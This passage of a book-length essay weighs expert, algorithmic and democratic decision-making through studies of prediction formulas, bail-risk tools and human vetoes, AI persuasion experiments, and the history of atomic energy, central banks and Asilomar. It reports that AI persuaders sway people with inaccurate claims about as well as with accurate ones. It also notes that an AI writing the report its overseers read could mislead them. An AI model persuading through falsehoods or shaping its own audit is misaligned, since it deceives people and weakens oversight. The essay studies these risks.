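In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on how well professionals predict what people will do. He collected about twenty studies that compared trained staff's predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with predictions made using a simple formula. In nearly all of them the formula did as well as the professionals or better.

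The two methods differ in how they combine information. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with a case conference. A formula multiplies each item by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it always produces the same prediction from the same file, while a psychologist may read that file differently on another day.

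William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 such comparisons in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Their advantage held across tasks and levels of professional experience, and it was larger when the professionals had interview data. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, says that no more than 5 percent of studies favoured the clinician.

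This result is easy to exaggerate. In close to half of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate, and *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The formulas also depended on people to decide what to predict and what to record. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it, so the studies support having formulas, rather than professionals, combine it. They don't support the idea that experts should replace ordinary people, because the people who did worse than the formulas were mostly experts.

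Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to see too many cases as exceptional.

### Experts on politics and economics

Philip Tetlock, another American psychologist, tested forecasts about countries, which are closer to the forecasts a government needs. From the 1980s he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a government would fall. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts over almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

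Many of the questions had three possible answers, roughly that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock could therefore compare the experts with a rule that gave each answer an equal chance. The experts did little better than this rule, and simple statistical extrapolations beat them. Specialists forecast no better in their own field than well-informed people from outside it, and experts whom journalists often consulted did worse than obscure ones. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds easily, while the worst explained everything by one big theory.

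These results count against Plato's view, and they also weaken Christiano's case for leaving the means to experts, since choosing means involves forecasting their effects. They don't support relying on ordinary voters either, because undergraduates who had read only short briefings did much worse than the experts. Knowledge helped up to about the level of someone who follows the news closely, and further expertise added little. That fits Brennan's examination, which would test basic knowledge, better than it fits rule by specialists.

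Some people do forecast well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites research on a later tournament, funded by the US government, in which the best forecasters were better than typical ones at separating useful information from noise. A supporter of rule by the competent could propose putting such people in charge, which would at least be a better way to choose guardians than fame or a doctorate. But these forecasters earned their reputation only on questions whose answers could later be checked.

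### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge who decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail is also making a forecast, and American courts have kept records of millions of these decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning program on such records from New York City to rank defendants by their risk of failing to return to court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent whom the program ranked riskiest. Of the defendants released from this group, 56 percent failed to appear and the police rearrested 63 percent.

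A full comparison is harder, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed him because of something that isn't in the file, such as a gang tattoo, and he may have been more dangerous than his record suggests. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, they may overrate the program. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the system the researchers want to improve.

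Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the lenient judge actually released the remaining 80, the records show how they behaved, and researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

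By this method, strict judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing about half as many additional people. They had jailed more people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy for all defendants, which could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. These numbers are less certain because the simulation relies on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

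Judges may also have other aims, such as keeping a parent with her children, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may be deliberate. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether each judge's decisions could result from accurate forecasts combined with any consistent set of preferences of the kinds he considered. In 758,027 New York City cases, at least 32 percent of the judges failed this test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The judges who passed may still forecast badly, because the test detects only mistakes that such preferences could not explain.

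A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to machines. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 bail hearings. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when it was hidden and about 25 percent when it was shown. Seeing it didn't make the decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone did worse than the judge, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

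Both results can be right, because the New York program learned complicated patterns from a very large number of cases, whereas a clerk could work out the Wisconsin score by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found only one court or parole system in the world, a Pennsylvania parole board, that used advanced machine learning to predict crime. They also cite a review of common pretrial tools. Given one person who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, these tools would rank the first as riskier between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Machines could probably make this narrow forecast much better than judges do, but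 most of the tools that courts have bought haven't done so.

### What a human veto adds

Most places that use a risk score to guide release decisions let judges overrule it, in the hope that they will notice relevant facts the score misses. Angelova and colleagues tested this in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared each judge with the risk score at the same release rate, so a judge who merely preferred to release more people didn't count as a bad forecaster.

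On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overruled the score, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done at least as well by overruling it at random.

The good judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the score about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar files. They differed in how they used information outside those files. In a survey, the good judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race. The others also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested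 for a violent crime while on release, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants.

So a court could get better decisions by letting only its best judges overrule the score. But it would first have to identify them, and doing so took years of records and some difficult statistics, even for a task with a fairly clear measure of success. A company that says its executives are exceptionally good at judging when to overrule a safety system would need evidence of this kind, not just reputation.

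Public accountability doesn't necessarily improve how judges use their power to overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Their caution is understandable, because voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a murder but can't hear about a jailed one who would have gone back to work. Like researchers, voters can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it harder for them to evaluate judges.

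A recommendation can also change who gets blamed for a decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright, the paper's author, thinks recommendations change how much a decision can hurt the judge. If the defendant later commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, so her power to overrule recommendations may protect her more than it protects anyone else.

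### Trusting machines too much and too little

People who supervise machines can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The same overseer can show both tendencies, for instance by approving everything for a year and then ignoring the system after one embarrassing error.

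Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did clearly better than people working alone, but slightly worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

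The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. In one set of experiments, people and an AI system tried to identify birds in photographs. The people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the people with the AI's advice 90 percent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. The people with advice reached 69 percent, less than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly reports that people who forecast more accurately tend to be better at telling when a model will help.

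This is a serious problem for human oversight, because a veto becomes less useful the more the machine outperforms the person holding it. The usual remedies may not help much. Across these experiments, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its confidence level made no significant difference. Assigning each part of a task in advance to either the person or the AI, whichever does it better, looked more promising, but only three of the experiments tested this.

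However, the experiments mostly measure average accuracy with machines that make mistakes but don't try to deceive people. The strongest reason for a veto over a powerful AI system is to stop a rare disaster or a system whose aims are wrong. Such a veto can be worth having even if it lowers accuracy in ordinary cases. In the off-switch game, too, an overseer's value depended on which errors she made as well as how many. Testing whether people would catch an AI system that was trying to deceive them would require very different experiments.

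Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people can't do the job these policies give them. He thinks such policies make matters worse because they create a false sense of security and let an agency adopt a bad algorithm, assign an official to oversee it, and blame that official when it fails. He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

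Green's proposal moves the final say from the official using the system to the public, which decides whether the system should be used at all. This answers much of the evidence above, because people who can't spot an error in a single case can still look at a year's results and withdraw the system. It does require someone independent to collect those results. American policymakers have so far mostly preferred the simpler remedy of human review, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes as the default safeguard in a wave of federal and state policies on government AI.

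### More recent evidence from law, medicine and forecasting

The last of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments appeared in mid-2023, which is old by the standards of AI, and the newer evidence is still patchy. Better systems won't necessarily improve human oversight, and may make it worse if the hotel-review pattern holds.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded in a 2026 review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges overrule them so often. They also found little evidence about when those overrides help. Both sides of the debate should take into account that even an accurate machine can leave decisions almost unchanged if people ignore it. The review mostly covers simple scoring tools, so it is a poor basis for estimating what the AI systems of 2026 could do in a courtroom.

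Evidence from medicine suggests that people who work with a machine may lose the skill they need to overrule it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the tool did, then within months doctors had begun to lose the skill they would need to take over from it, much sooner than the thirty years in the example of the city that forgot how to drive.

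In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had overtaken the general public on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of predictions about real events, but still trailed the best human forecasters. It projected that the models would catch up with them around late 2026. Simple extrapolations were already beating Tetlock's experts decades earlier, so defenders of democratic control would be unwise to base their argument on people remaining better at prediction.

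### Machines that persuade

An AI system that can't overrule people may still be able to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four experiments testing how well AI can do this. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

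In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something harmless. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. None of this was enough:

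| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

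Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity. That effect had also disappeared some months later. The participants were paid volunteers reading messages from strangers about subjects on which many probably had no strong views. The AI may find it harder to outperform a friend, and most people won't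 spend fifteen minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them.

Even a short-lived effect could matter in an election, since it only has to last until polling day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could pass to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which could decide what positions their models will argue for. This is another reason to doubt that a company that only sells AI leaves the distribution of political power unchanged. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists against richer opponents, and some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders. Whether AI persuasion concentrates political influence or spreads it depends a good deal on who controls access to the systems.

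This evidence suggests that people looking for a wise AI to obey would find a persuasive but dishonest system about as convincing as an honest one, so the fact that a system convinces them is weak evidence that it should. That undermines the proposal for rule by the competent, though its defenders will also see more proof here that voters are easily led. The same problem affects the suggestion that wise rulers could govern by advice, without final authority, because advice leaves people free only if they can tell good advice from bad.

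Overseers face a version of this problem when the system they are checking writes the report they read. The experiments did not test trained auditors, who know more about their subject than the public does. But knowledge helped the participants only a little. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An auditor could limit the length of an AI system's explanations and take time to check their claims. That would remove the advantage of volume, although the restricted AI in the experiments was still as persuasive as a coached debater. It would be safer to look at logs and test results that the system can't write or edit.

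### Questions without a right answer

These experiments all depend on questions with answers that can be checked. A bird belongs to one species, a defendant either returns to court or doesn't, and Tetlock wrote his questions so that later events would show which answers were right. For questions of this kind, there is strong evidence that people make avoidable mistakes, and nearly as strong evidence that a well-made formula can reduce them.

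Even in bail decisions, accurate prediction settles only part of the question. Suppose a perfectly calibrated program gives each of 100 defendants a 20 percent chance of committing a crime before trial. Jailing them all prevents crimes by about 20 people and locks up about 80 who would have committed none. Releasing them all spares those 80 but allows the crimes. The program can't determine which is better, and a more accurate one would reduce the conflict without removing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that setting the level of risk at which a tool labels someone "high risk" is a normative choice, not an empirical one. Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that the Wisconsin recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions also depends partly on how much harm one thinks an unnecessary demand for bail does.

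Designers who train a system on factual labels and then use it to enforce a rule can make it harsher than the people it was supposed to imitate. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares labels from people who noted only facts, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, with labels from people who decided whether the dog broke a building's rules. The first group's answers implied more violations than the second group found. People apparently make allowances when they apply a rule, and labels that record only facts leave those allowances out.

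Most political choices are even harder to check against a correct answer. A government deciding whether to close a coal mine would be foolish to trust a minister's hunch about jobs and energy prices over a model with a good record. But no later event will show how much a town's way of life was worth, so nobody can run Meehl's comparison on that question.

This supports democratic control less than it may seem to, because many political disasters begin with a bad forecast. Leaders start wars they wrongly expect to win quickly, and regulators approve banks that collapse. Better predictions would help the people who die or lose their savings, whatever they think of the aims. A public that wants to keep the final say over goals has good reason to let machines correct its predictions, provided it can check those corrections against events.

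## The historical record of rule by experts

Governments have often handed dangerous or technical powers to specialists, and these cases are more relevant to who should control AI than bail hearings are. Specialists have managed atomic energy, interest rates and gene splicing for long enough to judge the results. In each case elected politicians could take the power back, at least on paper, so none of them is a test of guardianship in Dahl's sense. Evidence about rulers whom nobody can vote out has to come from comparing whole countries.

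### Atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check that they kept the promise.

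*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave several reasons why inspections alone could not be relied on to stop countries from building atomic bombs. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps, so a country could get most of the way to a bomb without violating an agreement. Inspectors can't look for a process they have never heard of, so they would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting and do their own research. But good scientists wouldn't want a job auditing others and looking for signs of bad faith. A single uranium plant of one type might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on people as well as instruments. And each country's suspicion that the others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

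*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving safer work to national governments. Its experts would understand the technology because they would be developing it. No single government could lawfully have overruled them, but one could have seized the plants on its own soil. The report therefore recommended spreading the plants among countries, so that a seizure would warn the others and leave them with plants of their own. It conceded that the plan would take a long time to put into operation, and the plan was never carried out. Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations, with penalties that the great powers could not veto. The Soviet Union refused it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

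The consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, relies on it, and only nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Alliances explain part of the difference, since a country protected by another's nuclear weapons has less need of its own.

AI raises the same choice between inspecting and owning. The first of Altman's three futures copies the atomic agency, and the second, in which laboratories join a single organisation, is closer to what the consultants wanted. Their point about knowledge largely applies to AI, because an auditor who has never heard of a training method is unlikely to find the risks in it. The physical comparison is much weaker. Enriching uranium takes a huge plant, whereas anyone who steals a finished AI model can copy it easily,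 so inspectors would have to concentrate on chips and data centres. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the nuclear negotiations for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans can win broad support when people are frightened, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical.

In the United States, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of the army. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. Presidents kept the authority to decide whether to use the bomb, and Congress could change the Commission's powers or abolish it.

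A second act, in 1954, made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the Commission two jobs, encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to *Our History*, an account by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Commission tried to protect the public without rules so strict that they would hold the industry back. During the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that its rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate the two jobs, and President Gerald Ford signed a law doing so that October (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One new agency took over energy research and development, and another, the NRC, took over safety.

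The Commission's members had the knowledge and were not selling anything, yet their double task still compromised them. An AI company that checks the safety of its own products has the same double task, and it also has shareholders. Democratic control did work here, but Congress took twenty years to remove a conflict that it had written into the law. Separating the jobs didn't prevent accidents. In 1979, small equipment failures at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about half of a reactor's core melting. By the NRC's own account, the regulator only then put much more emphasis on training operators and on small failures that can grow into large ones.

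Citizens could argue about nuclear reactors because they knew where they were, but they knew much less about nuclear weapons. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy made it easier for France to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its nuclear tests in Polynesia.

### Dahl on nuclear guardians

In 1953, Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book that he gave in Chile while the country was under military rule. In the lecture, he explains that he chose this example because no other policy gives guardianship better support, since few are as technical and none could kill so many people. If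 guardians should not have the last word on nuclear weapons, he argues, it is hard to see where they should.

Dahl begins with five moral questions. Could a nuclear war ever be justified? Is it right to threaten one to prevent it? When, if ever, should a country use nuclear weapons? Which targets are permissible? When would surrender be better? He draws on a 1983 pastoral letter in which the American Catholic bishops condemned starting a nuclear war and retaliating against enemy cities, even after an attack on American ones, but reluctantly accepted deterrence. Technical skill can't answer these questions or remove them. In a 1962 West German war game, the players chose only military targets, yet 10 to 15 million people would have died. Dahl doubts experts' moral judgment in general, including that of the few people who make nuclear policy, and he adds that their training may even have dulled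 their moral sense.

A supporter of guardianship could answer that the circle should then include people with moral insight as well as technical knowledge. Dahl replies that no art or science combines the two. He suggests a test for anyone who claims otherwise: let them write policies in a dozen fields, and have experts in each field examine the results. Many of a specialist's judgments also rest on hunches about how the world works. Ordinary people tend to believe Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will, and Dahl thinks nuclear planners could have used more of this belief. His examples are:

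- The United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. By the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead.
- In 1982 the American centre that was supposed to warn of a nuclear attack still had no reliable emergency power supply.
- An officer follows the president everywhere with a locked case, the "Football", which holds the coded messages for ordering a launch. The man in charge of it from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's later wrote that no president could open it. If the officer carrying it had collapsed on the way, someone would have had to blow it open.

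Dahl also uses an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when the researchers describe the same options differently, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones. Nuclear policy is harder because nobody knows the probabilities. Dahl says there can be no expert answer to a choice between a strategy that has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely but would kill nearly all Americans if it failed, and one that is much less likely to prevent war but would kill about a quarter of them.

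Dahl's last objection is that guardians would hold their authority permanently, so the people could get it back only by revolution. He adds that twentieth-century authoritarian rulers claimed to be guardians of the common good, that their subordinates fed them distorted information, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose such rulers, train them or remove the bad ones.

Dahl concludes that democracy is the better choice in both the worst case and the best case. He considers an imperfect democracy a misfortune but an imperfect dictatorship an abomination, and he argues that even perfect guardians would deny everyone else the freedom to help make the laws they live under. Citizens who govern themselves will make mistakes, but he thinks they will learn from them.

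That last point is weak for nuclear weapons, Dahl's subject, because a country might not survive a nuclear war to learn from it. The disease experiment also doesn't show that the public would judge better than the planners, since the wording sways both groups. And the American planners were officials in a democracy, so their blunders are partly failures of democratic control. Dahl would answer that voters controlled them only loosely, which made them guardians in practice. His strongest claim still holds, because nothing in the planners' record suggests that they were better moral judges than other people.

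It is less clear what democratic control of nuclear weapons would look like. A president who learns of incoming missiles has minutes to respond, so the public can't take part then, but it could settle some rules in advance, such as never using the weapons first. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that no theory of nuclear strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. Dahl later proposed that a mini-public of about a thousand people, which he called a "minipopulus", spend a year or so on a single issue. That would help with the five moral questions but not with the missing power supply.

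### Central banks

Central banks are the favorite example of defenders of expert authority. A politician facing an election has reason to keep interest rates low, because low rates create jobs before they raise prices. If everyone expects this, prices rise anyway. Many countries have therefore given central bank officials the power to set interest rates and made it hard for politicians to interfere.

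Some central banks' powers are much harder for elected governments to change than others. The American Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers by ordinary law. The British government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it, and the Treasury can take over in an emergency. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to amend, so in practice it is close to permanent.

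*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries. Those where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The paper found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to reduce inflation without harming either. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

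The sample of sixteen countries was small, and the countries had not adopted central bank independence at random. Posen (1995) raised the second objection in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, arguing that a powerful financial sector that dislikes inflation can produce both an independent bank and low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that researchers had to turn legal wording into numerical scores, and that they combined periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform quite differently.

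Later work covered more countries. Only 6 of 70 emerging and developing economies had central banks with little independence in 2003, down from 32 of 51 in the 1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* finds that independence did more to explain falling inflation in these economies than in rich countries. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, offer as an explanation that independence went with lower inflation mainly where politicians faced moderate constraints on their power. In Britain, where constraints were strong, politicians had already brought inflation down before they freed the Bank of England. Zimbabwe made its central bank more independent in 1995, but Robert Mugabe's government could ignore the law, and inflation kept climbing.

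Acemoglu and colleagues also found some evidence that politicians who lose one policy tool use another. Government spending rose in Colombia and Argentina after both countries made their central banks independent in the early 1990s. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from any of these findings, because governments often made the central bank independent as part of a larger package against inflation. Even so, Zimbabwe is a problem for anyone who wants experts to replace accountable government, because the experts there needed politicians who obeyed the law.

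Between 2021 and 2023 independent central banks failed to control inflation, the task that justified their independence. Consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the United States in the year to June 2022, and inflation in Britain and the euro area passed 10 percent that autumn. For much of 2021 Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, described the rise as transitory, and the Fed kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022. Shortages after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused much of the inflation, and no interest rate could have prevented that part. Once the banks raised rates, inflation fell faster than many economists had expected. It was near 3 percent in the United States by mid-2023, without the recession many had predicted.

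In May 2022, when inflation was above 8 percent, the Senate could have denied Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell a second term, but it confirmed him. One can read this as sensible patience or as a failure of accountability. Turkey gives some idea of what can happen when politicians do remove central bankers. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, had dismissed several central bank governors, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

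Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a democracy may delegate like this at all. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he accepts an agency insulated from daily politics only under these conditions:

- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency meets it.
- The public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable, and missing it does serious social harm.
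- Politicians would find it hard to keep to the goal themselves.
- The agency's tools will probably work, and experts outside it can criticise how it uses them.
- The agency doesn't make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power.
- The legislature has committees able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement itself.
- Society can give the officials enough prestige that they care about doing the job well.

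He also wants the law to determine who votes on decisions, how the agency explains them and what happens in an emergency. Ordinary interest-rate policy meets most of these conditions. Buying bonds on an enormous scale, as central banks did after 2008, is harder to reconcile with the fifth, because it raises the price of assets that rich people own.

Applied to AI, Tucker's conditions would permit some expert bodies and rule out others. An agency that tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a fairly clear goal that nearly everyone shares. An agency that decided how fast machines may replace workers would routinely decide who gains and who loses. Both would have trouble finding outside critics, since so many people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

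### The scientists' pause at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. No government had rules for this, so scientists controlled it by default. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues objected to the experiment, and he postponed it. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they knew more.

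As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to keep postponing the riskiest experiments and to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned the agreement into rules for its grant-holders in 1976.

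This case supports the safest-hands argument about as well as any in the historical record. The people who understood the danger noticed it first and, before anyone had been hurt, gave up research they wanted to do. They also made the rules easy to revise. Government scientists later put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found little danger, which helped justify looser rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the scientists had exaggerated the danger.

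Senator Edward Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed the pause and scientists alone had lifted it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha make this a central complaint in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), arguing that experts who define the problem as laboratory safety have already decided which public worries count. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then building a large, secret biological weapons programme.

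In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some gene-splicing research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, to review it. After several months the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The board showed neither the ignorance nor the panic that some scientists had expected, although one board in a university city is a small sample.

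AI researchers have copied Asilomar deliberately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a meeting there in 2017 and published the Asilomar AI Principles. However, the researchers of 1974 had an easier task. Most of them depended on a few public funders that could withdraw a grant, and the first company founded to exploit the new technique opened only in 1976. When an AI company pauses, its rivals can gain customers by carrying on. Biologists could also test the danger on mice, but nobody can safely test the loss of control of a superintelligence on a small scale.

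### Democracies and autocracies

All these experts worked under governments that could overrule them. Dahl thought the results were much worse when nobody could, and he blamed undemocratic leaders for the century's worst blunders. Economists have since tested parts of this claim.

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared countries that became democratic with others that had similar recent growth, because dictatorships often fall during recessions and some recovery would follow anyway. They estimated that 25 years after a country became democratic, its income per person was about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly 0.7 percent a year, a worthwhile gain but easy to miss in a single country. The main objection is that countries don't become democratic at random.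 To address this, they also used regional waves of democratisation, but neighbours share trade and economic shocks as well as political ideas.

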